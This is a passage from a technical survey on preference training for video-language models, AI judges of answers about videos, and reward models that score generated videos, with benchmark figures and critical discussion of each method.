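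Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* and call it TPO. They select a segment of a video, caption its frames and have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write questions from the captions. The video-language model produces the better answer from that segment and the worse answer from either frames elsewhere in the video or only some of the segment's frames. DPO then trains the model to prefer the better answer when given the whole video, so it has to find the relevant part itself.

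The answer intended to be worse is not always worse, because a model may guess correctly from the wrong frames or make a mistake with the right ones. GPT-4o-mini therefore reads the captions and removes doubtful pairs, so the method again relies on a judge that depends on captions. With this filter, training raised LongVA's accuracy on LongVideoBench, a long-video benchmark, from 51.3% to 54.2%, compared with only 52.5% without it.

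Fine-tuning LongVA on the better answers alone brought it to only 52.7%, so the worse answers contributed something beyond extra training. TPO also helped the model use more frames. On MLVU, another long-video benchmark, the original LongVA did worse with 128 frames than with 64, while the TPO-trained version continued to improve.

In *VideoPASTA*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) ask a model to make specific mistakes. The model writes the better answer from 32 frames. It writes the worse answers from fewer frames, with instructions to make errors such as describing two successive actions as simultaneous or treating a returning car as a new one. They made 90,000 pairs from 3,000 videos, and a text model, Qwen2.5-32B, rejected 92% of them, leaving 7,020. The text model can check whether two answers contradict each other, but it can't reliably check which is true without seeing the video.

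Withholding frames seems to have mattered more than the misleading instructions. When both answers came from 32 frames, training the newer model Qwen2.5-VL raised its accuracy on Video-MME only from 62.2% to 62.4%. When the worse answers came from fewer frames, accuracy reached 64.1%. One possible reason is that instructing a model to answer incorrectly, when it has enough frames to answer correctly, produces errors unlike its ordinary mistakes.

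LongVPO applies the idea to much longer inputs without labelled long videos. Huang and colleagues join short clips into one long video and ask about a single clip. They treat the model's answer from that clip as better than an answer from the other clips. They remove clips that look too similar, because these would spoil the contrast. Adding one similar clip back lowered accuracy on MLVU from 72.9% to 69.8%.

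DPO requires further computation with long videos, because the frozen starting model must also calculate the probability of each answer. Huang and colleagues give the starting model only the relevant clip, while the policy processes the whole sequence. This cut training time to about 70% of the time needed when the starting model also gets the full video. It also improved results, because the starting model handles long inputs badly.

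The second stage uses real long videos. A text model reads captions of the scenes, writes a question that requires several of them, and lists the scenes it used. The video-language model's answer from all the listed scenes is treated as the better one, and its answer from only some of them, or from unrelated scenes, as the worse one. The two stages together use about 16,000 pairs.

| Accuracy before and after training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
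|---|---|---|---|
| TPO on LongVA | 51.3% → 54.2% | 58.8% → 61.7% | 52.6% → 55.1% |
| TPO on LLaVA-Video | 58.2% → 60.1% | 70.8% → 71.1% | 63.3% → 65.6% |
| VideoPASTA on InternVL2.5 | 52.9% → 56.7% | 59.5% → 63.4% | 57.9% → 62.0% |
| VideoPASTA on Qwen2.5-VL | 60.7% → 61.5% | 68.7% → 69.2% | 62.2% → 64.1% |
| LongVPO on InternVL2.5 | 62.7% → 66.6% | 67.6% → 74.1% | 61.1% → 64.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the test conditions differ. InternVL2.5's baseline score on LongVideoBench is almost 10 points higher in the LongVPO test than in the VideoPASTA test, perhaps partly because the model received up to 512 frames instead of 32. Using more frames can also make a method's gain look larger. Without extra training, InternVL2.5 scored 64.2% on Video-MME with 64 frames and 61.1% with 512, so most of LongVPO's gain on that benchmark recovers accuracy lost to the longer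 input. LongVPO's gains on the other two benchmarks remain when measured against the 64-frame scores.

"Long" is also used loosely, since videos average about 8 minutes in LongVideoBench, 11 in MLVU and 17 in Video-MME. TPO raised LongVA's accuracy by 4.4 points on Video-MME's medium-length videos but by only 1.2 points on its longest ones, which average 40 minutes. LVBench, where videos average over an hour, is a harder test, and LongVPO raised InternVL2.5's score on it from 45.2% to 50.1%.

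Pairs from a caption judge did worse in these comparisons. Kulkarni and Fazli trained four newer models on the LLaVA-Hound pairs, and three of them lost between 1.5 and 4.4 points on LongVideoBench. Li and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points for LongVA, about half the gain from TPO. An older model wrote the answers in those pairs, and newer models may make different mistakes, so the captions may not be the cause of the weaker results.

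*AVC-DPO* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs by changing the prompt while keeping the frames the same. A model captions each video twice, once from a general request and once from a request for detail about either time or space. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, scores both captions, and the researchers keep the pair only if the detailed caption scores higher by a clear margin. Average accuracy on a captioning benchmark rose from 43.9% to 51.1% with the spatial pairs and to 47.7% with the temporal ones, but the method was not tested on long videos. Because the general caption may also be true, these pairs teach a preference for detail more than for accuracy. The model trained on spatial pairs wrote captions averaging 680 tokens even when asked for one sentence.

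Altering the frames gives a clearer contrast, but it mainly trains a model to find and use the right evidence. Choosing between two answers both based on the right frames still requires a judge.

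## How often do AI judges pick the better answer about a video?

Researchers test a judge by giving it pairs of answers, where they already know which is better, and counting how often it picks the better one. On the first large test for video, in September 2025, the best judge was right 63.6% of the time. The best judges in two tests from late 2026 reached 75% and 79%, but those tests use different pairs and scoring rules, so the difference does not directly measure progress.

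### VideoRewardBench

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, collected 1,563 preference pairs about videos of up to ten minutes and tested 28 judges on them. Some judges were general models following a prompt, and others were models trained to evaluate answers. The pairs cover four areas:

- **Perception** (696 pairs). In 283 pairs the answers are long descriptions, and people chose the better one. In the other 413 each answer is just an option or a yes or no, and the answer key decides.
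- **Knowledge** (238 pairs) and **reasoning** (278 pairs). One model wrote both answers in each pair, with its reasoning, and only one reaches the correct result.
- **Safety** (351 pairs). The question sounds harmless until it is combined with the video, and the better answer avoids giving harmful help.

| Accuracy, September 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | LLaVA-Critic-72B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
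|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, long answers | 70.7% | 65.0% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Perception, short answers | 55.9% | 48.4% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 48.4% |
| Knowledge | 65.5% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning | 67.3% | 58.3% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| Safety | 62.7% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Overall | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Overall, leaving out safety | 63.9% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

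Nine judges scored higher than GPT-4o, which the paper's abstract names as the top judge. With this many pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 2.4 points either way, so the three leaders are effectively tied overall. Gemini is clearly ahead when the safety pairs are excluded.

Safety is worth looking at separately because the prompt for the general models didn't mention it. The prompt listed criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and detail, so a judge that marked down a refusal may have been following instructions. This could help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 44.7% on safety when the 7B version of the same model scored 80.1%.

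The overall score is the share of all pairs that a judge gets right, so a judge that picked an answer at random for every pair would score 50%. But some judges declare a tie or give no readable verdict, and neither counts as correct. A judge that did this on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 40%. Ties and unreadable verdicts may therefore partly explain the lowest scores, such as Flex-Judge's 34.6%.

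The choice of questions can also push scores below 50%. For short answers, knowledge and reasoning, Zhang and colleagues dropped every question that a small Alibaba model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered correctly. A judge that makes the same mistakes as that model will tend to pick the wrong answer on the remaining questions. Two related models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored only about 38% on the short answers. The filter also makes the test harder than ordinary training data, so a judge with 60% accuracy here would probably do better on a typical set of pairs.

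Asking a judge several times helped. Zhang and colleagues collected nine verdicts per pair, reversed the order of the answers for about half of them, and took the majority. This raised Claude-3.7-Sonnet's accuracy by 10.6 points compared with a single verdict, but required nine times as many calls to the judge.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, ran newer judges on VideoRewardBench in April 2026. They report each judge's average across the five sets of pairs, counting the two kinds of perception separately. GPT-5 scored 68.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.5% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.8%. The best score rose by about four points from 2025, when Gemini-2.5-Pro led with 64.4% by the same measure.

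Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 63.2% in the new test, close to its earlier result, but two other judges' scores changed greatly. R1-Reward, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 38.4% to 61.2%. LLaVA-Critic-7B fell from 56.9% to 14.7%, and from 77.5% to 1.4% on safety. Yang and colleagues attribute its weak results to its training on still images, but the earlier test used the same model. A score of 1.4% is so far below chance that the most likely cause is a failure to produce or read the verdicts. For some judges, the test software affects the score far more than the choice of model does.

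GRPO also requires a judge to compare a whole group of answers, which is harder than picking the better of two. Yang and colleagues built a second test with 495 questions and four answers to each, ranked using crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-5 picked the top answer 50.1% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash 52.3%, compared with 25% for random choice. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%, since people often disagree about which of several decent answers is best.

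Their own reward model scores all the answers in a single pass. With four answers about a video, this was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring each answer separately, and it was more accurate. When they trained both kinds of reward model from the same 4B model on the same data, the one that scored answers together found the best of four 47.1% of the time, and the one that scored them separately 37.6%. A second base model gave a similar result, 47.5% versus 40.6%. At least with four answers, seeing the alternatives seems to help a trained judge more than it hurts.

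### VURB: longer answers and repeated votes

Wei and colleagues objected that VideoRewardBench often gives judges little to examine, because its answers average only 104 words and only about a third include written reasoning. They also objected that each judge compared each pair only once, so its verdict could depend on which answer came first.

Their own benchmark, VURB (May 2026), has 2,100 pairs of answers, including the 445 pairs about long videos described earlier. Every answer includes its reasoning, and answers average more than 1,100 words. The two answers in a pair differ in length by less than 25%, which makes length a poor clue to quality. As with the long-video pairs, each judge votes eight times and a tie counts as an error.

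GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and Seed1.6-VL-Thinking 62.6%. VideoDRM, the reward model that Wei and colleagues trained on video and image pairs, reached 63.8%. VideoGRM, a second model that reads both answers and explains its choice, reached 59.3%. Both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 52.4% as a prompted judge.

VideoDRM's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and the scoring rule favours VideoDRM. It gives the same scores every time, so it never loses credit through a tied vote, as GPT-5.2 can. Its training data may also have helped, because two of the five models that wrote VURB's answers also wrote the answers VideoDRM trained on, and it could have learned their typical mistakes. Still, VideoDRM scored 64.7% on VideoRewardBench, about a point above Gemini-2.5-Pro, so its skill carries over to other answers.

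Wei and colleagues argue that more votes reduce the effect of answer order and make the test more reliable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 52.8% with two votes to 62.9% with eight. But the accuracy of a judge that flipped a coin would rise from 25% to 36% over the same range, because ties, which don't count as correct, become rarer. The rule for ties could therefore account for much of GPT-5.2's improvement.

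The order of the answers clearly matters, though. Wei and colleagues measured the gap between how often each judge chose the first answer and how often it chose the second. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.2, equivalent to choosing one position 60% of the time and the other 40%, and 40 points for MiMo-VL-7B, an open model from Xiaomi.

A judge with this accuracy can still be useful. The researchers had a model write eight answers to each question in Video-Holmes, a set of reasoning questions about videos, and kept the questions where some answers were right and others wrong. Of these answers, 44.7% were correct, compared with 63.5% of the ones VideoDRM chose. However, VideoDRM had trained on other questions from the same set, and on Video-MME it did only slightly better than taking the most common of the eight answers.

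### Judges from late 2026

*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges on roughly 100-hour collections of related videos. A Gemini model wrote a correct answer to each question, then four versions with increasingly serious visual mistakes, such as a wrong colour or gesture. A judge could not detect these mistakes from the transcript. A search program selected 128 frames for the judge, which then chose the more accurate of two versions.

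*FVScore* (2026) compares AI judges with people on 150 pairs of written feedback about videos. A judge can also call a tie, so choosing at random would be right about a third of the time.

| Judge | PlaylistEval, September 2026 | FVScore, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | not tested |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5% | not tested |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.2% | 79.0% |
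| Minimax-M3 | not tested | 74.4% |
| People | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| Random choice | 50% | about 33% |

AI judges came much closer to people in FVScore than in PlaylistEval. In FVScore, Gemini-3.1-Pro agreed with the majority of human raters almost as often as one rater agreed with the others. In PlaylistEval, the best judge was almost 18 points behind people. One reason is that FVScore depends partly on opinion, on which people differ, while PlaylistEval has a definite answer that must be found in a very large amount of video.

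Most of the errors in PlaylistEval occurred because the judge never received the evidence it needed. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% the search had missed the relevant part of the video, and in another 15% it found the right half-minute but the sampled frames missed the deciding moment. In only about 6%, the judge misread a frame it had received. Improving the search might therefore help more than improving the judge.

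Training on short videos did not prepare judges for this task. Three models trained to evaluate answers or videos scored between 47.8% and 52.7%, no better than guessing. Some of the weaker general models also reversed about half their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, as random guessing would. Gemini-3.7-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Max were largely consistent, so the strongest judges seem to be becoming less sensitive to order.

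Splitting an answer into claims may make judging more consistent. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), three judges from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 families decided whether answers about films asserted, contradicted or left out each of 27,875 claims. Their agreement was fairly high, with kappa between 0.71 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, judges can also agree on the same mistake.

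### Judges that approve of nearly everything

A judge that scores answers one at a time can fail by giving them all the same score. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had five video-language models rate answers from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with those of text-only models, which had a correct reference answer instead of the video. The strictest text-only method, which they treated as the most reliable, was a debate between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

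The two weakest video judges, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, rated almost every answer about 4. One group of questions asked about actions that never happened. LLaMA-VID's answers to these received an average rating of 1.11 from the debate, 1.82 from GPT-4o and 3.96 from Video-LLaVA. The table shows the ratings on a second dataset of 4,000 answers.

| Judge | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Agreement with the debate (kappa) |
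|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 5 | 0 | 78 | 3,917 | 0 | 0.02 |
| InternVL2 | 301 | 697 | 778 | 2,171 | 53 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 756 | 776 | 1,078 | 581 | 809 | 0.44 |
| Debate with reference answers | 1,627 | 1,145 | 570 | 421 | 237 | – |

If a judge inflates every answer's score equally, the ranking doesn't change, but bad answers pass when the judge accepts or rejects answers against a fixed standard. Video-LLaVA's ratings are useless for either ranking or filtering because they barely separate one answer from another.

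To see whether combining judges helps, Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the reviews of four weaker judges and asked it for a final rating. Averaged over 11 kinds of question, GPT-4o's agreement with the debate fell from 0.41 to 0.23. Liu and Zhang then gave it only the reviews from the judges that had agreed most with the debate on that kind of question. For five of the 11 kinds, the printed results are the same as with all four judges, so the selection apparently changed nothing. For the other six, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.42, still below the 0.47 that GPT-4o reached alone. The experiment shows that reading weaker judges' reviews before deciding could mislead GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that voting fails.

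Liu and Zhang also fine-tuned Video-LLaVA to understand videos better. Its ratings stayed high and its agreement with the debate improved only slightly, so better understanding alone was not enough to make it a good judge.

Liu and Zhang did not check the debate against human ratings. It may have been too strict with answers that included true details the reference answers lacked. GPT-4o also took part in the debate, which could have raised its agreement with the debate's verdicts when it served as a video judge. *ReactionBench* (2026) offers some support for text-only judges. On 84 items about people's reactions to videos, such a judge agreed with individual human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, though the correlation was only moderate in both cases, at about 0.44. Video-LLaVA would still look like a weak judge even if the debate was wrong, because the answers can hardly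 all have deserved a 4.

Newer judges can also be lenient, and the prompt can make them more so. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) used two sets of video questions to test how sample verdicts in a judge's prompt affect its decisions. The judge accepted more answers when most of the samples were "yes", but did not become stricter when most were "no". The proposed explanation is that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so negative examples first have to cancel that tendency.

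### What wrong labels do to training

A judge that is right 65% of the time would mark the worse answer as better in about 3,500 of 10,000 preference pairs. Whether that ruins the training depends on how the errors are distributed.

If the judge's errors are random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by about 65 to 35 in any large group of similar pairs. Training still moves the policy in the right direction, but the signal is weaker. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these labels would score good answers about 0.6 higher than bad ones, compared with 2.9 if the labels were right 95% of the time. Training on more pairs can partly make up for the weaker signal.

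Now suppose the judge always picks the more detailed answer, which is correct in 6,500 of the 10,000 pairs. The judge is again right 65% of the time, but a model trained on its labels would learn to favor detail.

| Number of labels, out of 10,000 pairs | Random errors | Always picks the more detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the correct answer as better | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Mark the more detailed answer as better | 5,450 | 10,000 |
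| Mark the plainer answer as better, when it is correct | 2,275 of 3,500 | 0 of 3,500 |

In the second case, every label favors the more detailed answer, even when the details are false. Collecting more pairs from the same judge or asking it to vote again would only strengthen this preference in a model trained on the labels, because the judge would make the same choice each time.

Sensitivity to order can produce either kind of error. If the answers appear in random order, a judge that favours the first one will help good and bad answers equally, and its mistakes will mostly add noise. If the newest version of the policy always comes first, the same bias will make that version look better than it is.

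A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or come from a consistent bias, and a well-balanced benchmark can hide how that bias would affect training. In VideoRewardBench, the better and worse answers average 103 and 105 words, so a judge that always chose the longer one would score about 50%. On training data where longer answers are more often correct, that judge would score higher, and a policy trained on its feedback would still learn to write longer answers.

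## How is a generated video given a score?

There is no single right video for the prompt "a man types while his cat watches", so a scorer for generated video has to predict what people would think of the result. It receives the prompt and a sample of frames, and it returns one rating, several ratings or a choice between two videos. Scorers learn from AI labels, human labels or both. In about 80% of comparisons on the main benchmark, the best scorer of 2025 chose the video that people preferred.

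### VideoPrefer: GPT-4V as the rater

In 2024, researchers had few human judgments of generated videos to learn from. The largest of three public datasets held 45,000 preferences. To get more preference data, *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) used GPT-4V to rate 54,000 videos, creating VideoPrefer, a dataset of 135,000 preferences.

They collected about 14,000 prompts, most of them from a public collection of prompts for video generators, and gathered four videos for each. Randomly chosen generators made nearly all the videos, but when a prompt was a caption of real footage, one of the four was the real clip.

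GPT-4V received frames from one video at a time and gave the video two scores from 1 to 5, one for following the prompt and one for quality, with a short reason for each. One prompt asked for a man typing on a portable computer in his room while a cat watches him. To earn a 4 for quality, a video needs sharpness, good exposure, vibrant colours, thoughtful composition, good motion and consistency over time.

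| Video | GPT-4V's reasons, in brief | Follows the prompt | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is there, but the man and the cat barely move | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Only the man's hand is visible, but it taps the keys and the picture is rich in detail | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | The cat lies on a couch instead of watching, the laptop changes shape and objects disappear | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Everything is there, but the motion is poor | 5 | 3 | 4 |

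Four videos make six pairs. Wu and colleagues averaged the two ratings before training their reward model, which leaves only three usable pairs here, and video 3 is the worse video in all of them. A model trained on these pairs learns nothing about whether a nearly still video that matches the prompt is better than a livelier one that leaves out most of the man. Keeping the two ratings separate would give nine preferences. The total of 135,000 preferences presumably counts each rating separately, because 14,000 prompts with six pairs each give at most 84,000.

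To check the labels, the researchers compared GPT-4V's judgments with people's on part of TVGE, a small human-labelled dataset. GPT-4V agreed with people 69.65% of the time, compared with 64.71% for Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Wu and colleagues call this very close to how often people agree with one another, about 70%, but that figure comes from work on text and still images. The check also covered only how well the videos matched their prompts, so it provides no evidence for the quality ratings, which depend on motion and consistency.

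The number of frames mattered too. GPT-4V's accuracy rose up to eight frames and then fell at ten, the most it could accept.

### VideoRM: a reward model trained on those ratings

VideoRM takes eight frames of a video and its prompt and returns a single score. Wu and colleagues built it from HPSv2, the model trained on human choices between images. They froze the parts that process images and text, and trained only an added network that relates the frames to one another. They made three versions and tested them on human preferences from three datasets.

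| Reward model | Training labels for video | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, frame by frame | None | 59.3% |
| VideoRM-H | Human | 65.8% |
| VideoRM-V | GPT-4V | 66.4% |
| VideoRM | Both | 67.5% |

GPT-4V's labels worked at least as well as human ones, even though VideoRM-H had trained on other samples from the datasets used in the test. But VideoPrefer was larger than the three human datasets combined, and both versions started from a model that had already learned from people's choices between images. The experiment shows that AI labels can extend human ones to video, but not that they could replace human labels from the start.

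Five raters also compared the videos that different scorers selected. For each of 200 prompts, a generator made 32 videos and each scorer selected its top three. The raters preferred VideoRM's selections to HPSv2's 65% of the time.

### VideoReward: three scores and room for ties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, hired professional annotators instead. The annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos that 12 generators had made from 16,000 prompts. For each pair, they chose the better video, or declared a tie, on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. Liu and colleagues used these judgments to train a reward model, VideoReward, to score videos in the annotators' place. They also used VideoReward to relabel the pairs before training a generator.

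VideoReward is a video-language model with 2 billion parameters and a score head, a final layer that outputs numbers instead of words. It samples two frames a second, so a longer video gets more frames. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better for judging motion than sampling a fixed number of frames.

Each of the three scores comes from its own marker in the input. The model processes its input in order, and the markers for visual and motion quality come before the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those two scores. Pairing the nearly still video of the man and the cat with a prompt about a racing car should lower only its text score. If all three scores came from one marker at the end, the same video could get a different visual score with a different prompt.

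Separate markers raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, but accuracy on visual quality fell slightly and overall accuracy barely changed. The main benefit is that a developer can see why a video scored badly and weight the three scores differently.

The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5, which allowed a direct test of whether ratings or comparisons work better. A reward model trained on the comparisons reached 72.6% accuracy overall, against 70.2% for one trained on the ratings. The difference was larger for motion, at 73.5% against 65.6%. People can often say which of two videos is better even when they would give both the same rating. In the example, videos 1 and 2 both average 4, but a direct comparison could still show which one people prefer.

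Some pairs really are too close to call, though, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a tie. Liu and colleagues used a version with a third outcome. In its standard form:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ e^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θ e^(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The constant θ sets how readily the model expects a tie. At θ = 1 ties disappear and the ordinary formula returns. Liu and colleagues set it to 5, which gives these probabilities:

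| Reward of A minus reward of B | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

When two videos are tied, training now moves their rewards closer together. Without this, the reward model gave many tied pairs clearly different rewards, and a generator trained on those rewards would learn to optimize for differences that people don't see. On visual quality, accuracy with ties included rose from 52.3% to 60.5%. Overall accuracy on pairs with a clear winner rose by less than a percentage point.

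### VisionReward: many small questions

Even three scores can hide their reasons. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, divide the judgment into 64 yes/no questions, such as whether the movement is smooth and whether the camera is stable. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Annotators answered the questions for 33,000 videos, giving about 2 million answers, and agreed 89% of the time. The researchers trained a video-language model to predict these answers, then used logistic regression to fit the weights to 1,795 pairs of videos that people had compared. This amounts to using the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward limited to a weighted sum.

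Suppose four of the questions carry these weights:

| Question | Weight | Video 1, nearly still | Video 3, laptop changes shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the movement smooth? | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the camera stable? | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Do objects keep their shape? | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Does the subject move clearly? | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Readers can see that video 1 wins because its objects keep their shape, and that more movement would raise its score. They can also easily check the weights for odd preferences. However, a weighted sum gives a "yes" to a given question the same value whatever the prompt. In this example, clear movement always adds 0.5, even if the prompt asks for a sleeping cat.

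Xu and colleagues built MonetBench, a test of 1,000 pairs of videos up to six seconds long. VisionReward chose the better video in 72.1% of the pairs with a clear winner, compared with 62.5% for HPSv2, which came second, and 48.3% for GPT-4o, which was given a prompt. On GenAI-Bench, an older test with two-second clips, VisionReward scored 74.4% and the image scorer PickScore scored 75.4%. Xu and colleagues conclude that single frames are enough for very short clips but not for longer ones. VisionReward also had an advantage on MonetBench because its training videos came from the same three generators as the test videos.

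### VideoScore2: an explanation with every rating

A score head gives no reasons, and yes/no answers give only brief ones. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to write an analysis of a video and then rate it from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match to the text, and agreement with physics and common sense. Before rating the nearly still video, the model might write that the man's hands never touch the keys.

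To create the training labels, fifteen annotators first rated about 27,000 videos and added short comments such as "low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude Sonnet 4 then received frames and the comments, but not the ratings, and wrote a full analysis with its own ratings. The researchers kept the annotator's rating if Claude's was within one point of it, and averaged the two if they differed by two points. If any ratings differed by three or more points, Claude tried again.

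In the part of the data where He and colleagues counted the differences, about 14% of labels were compromises between a person and Claude, whose ratings were two points apart. The model also learned from the analyses, some of which GPT-5-mini had edited to fit the final ratings, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

After supervised fine-tuning, He and colleagues trained the model further with GRPO. The model received a reward of 1 for matching all three ratings, less if some were one point off, and nothing if any was further off. On 500 test videos, it matched the human rating exactly 44.4% of the time and came within one point 90.8% of the time. The best earlier scorer reached 38.4% and 86.8%, and GPT-5, given the same instructions, reached 26.2% and 69.0%. "Within one point" is a lenient standard, since a scorer that always answered 3 would meet it for every video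 rated 2, 3 or 4.

Before any GRPO, He and colleagues also trained versions on ratings with and without the written analyses. The last two tests in the table use other researchers' ratings of single videos.

| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | With analyses | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one video, own test | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Comparing two videos, VideoGen-RewardBench | 50.8% | 54.7% |
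| Comparing two videos, T2VQA-DB | 52.4% | 58.6% |
| Rating one video, MJ-Bench-Video | 66.9% | 59.1% |
| Rating one video, VideoPhy2 | 30.0% | 21.8% |

Writing an analysis helped the model rate a single video but made it worse at telling which of two videos was better. The model looks at each video separately, so two similar videos may get similar analyses and the same rating.

He et al. try to capture finer differences by multiplying each rating by the probability the model assigned to it. As written, their formula turns a 4 with 60% probability into 2.4 and a 3 with 90% probability into 2.7, so an uncertain 4 ranks below a confident 3. The weighting hardly changed the result on VideoGen-RewardBench but helped considerably on T2VQA-DB.

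### UnifiedReward: ratings and comparisons in one model

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward, a model that either rates one video or picks the better of two, depending on the instruction. It can also judge images and answers to questions. It outputs its verdict as text and has no score head.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, so Wang and colleagues combine the two methods to find a clear winner and loser among ten videos. UnifiedReward compares the videos in five pairs, rates all ten, and then picks the highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser.

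UnifiedReward's training data combine about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. For generated video, they include 10,000 pairs and about 57,000 ratings, 20,000 of which come from LiFT, a project based on human feedback. The data also include 17,000 pairs of answers about videos that ChatGPT judged for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. UnifiedReward therefore learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, although the paper describes the whole collection as human preferences.

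The mixture of training data seems to have helped a great deal. The table shows how accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, changed as Wang and colleagues added other kinds of data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 50.2% |
| Generated videos | 62.4% |
| Generated videos, and answers about videos | 64.9% |
| Generated videos and generated images | 70.7% |
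| All four kinds, including answers about images | 79.3% |

When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on generated videos for as many steps as the full model, accuracy rose only to 63.1%, so longer training alone doesn't explain the full model's gain. But the full model saw new examples where the other saw the same ones repeatedly, so some of the gain could still come from having more varied examples of any kind.

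### UnifiedReward-Think: comparing in writing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained UnifiedReward to reason before it chooses, and called the result UnifiedReward-Think. It receives both videos, scores each on several criteria, and chooses the one with the higher total. For videos 1 and 2 of the man and the cat, it might give video 1 more points for matching the prompt and video 2 more for motion.

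The model first trained on 5,000 explanations that GPT-4o had written about pairs of images, to learn their format. Then it wrote its own reasoning for a larger set of pairs, including videos, and trained on the cases where it chose correctly. Finally, it trained with GRPO on the pairs it had got wrong, with one reward for the correct choice and another for the correct format.

| Stage | VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties |
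|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 79.3% |
| After copying GPT-4o's format | 76.8% |
| After training on its own correct reasoning | 79.7% |
| After GRPO | 80.5% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no written reasoning | 79.5% |

Written reasoning added about one point of accuracy here, and the trained model still reached 79.9% when it answered directly. The gain was larger on GenAI-Bench, where the full method scored 82.3% and GRPO without reasoning scored 78.4%.

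A correct choice is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than Wang and colleagues claim. They argue that it confirms the reasoning, because the model derives the choice from its scores. But with only two options, a model can misjudge every criterion and still pick the right video. GRPO then rewards the faulty reasoning along with the choice.

### FIRM-Video: checks first, then a score

*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem by reversing the order. AI models first check specific points about a video, a formula turns most of the results into scores, and a model writes the explanation last. The method has a separate procedure for each of three criteria.

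For following the prompt, a text model divides the prompt into yes/no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A second model answers them from the frames and counts anything it can't verify as a "no". The score is the share of the total importance that the video satisfies. The list for the man and the cat might look like this:

| Question | Importance | Video 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a man? | 5 | Yes |
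| Is he typing on a portable computer? | 4 | Yes |
| Is there a cat? | 4 | Yes |
| Is the cat watching him? | 3 | No |
| Are they in a room? | 2 | Yes |

Video 3 satisfies 15 of 18 points, or 0.83, which the method converts to a rating out of 5.

The second criterion, world coherence, covers physics, common sense and consistency over time. A model lists the people, objects and actions in the video without receiving the prompt, so it can't report things just because the prompt mentions them. A text model then writes questions to check each item, using the prompt only to avoid penalising intended fantasy. If a laptop in the video fails two of its four checks, it scores 0.5. The method then averages the scores of all items, weighted by importance, so a crowded scene doesn't lose points just because it raises more questions.

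Scoring perceptual quality, such as sharpness and flicker, is simpler. One model checks the video for each defect on a general, human-written list, and writes its explanation and rating together.

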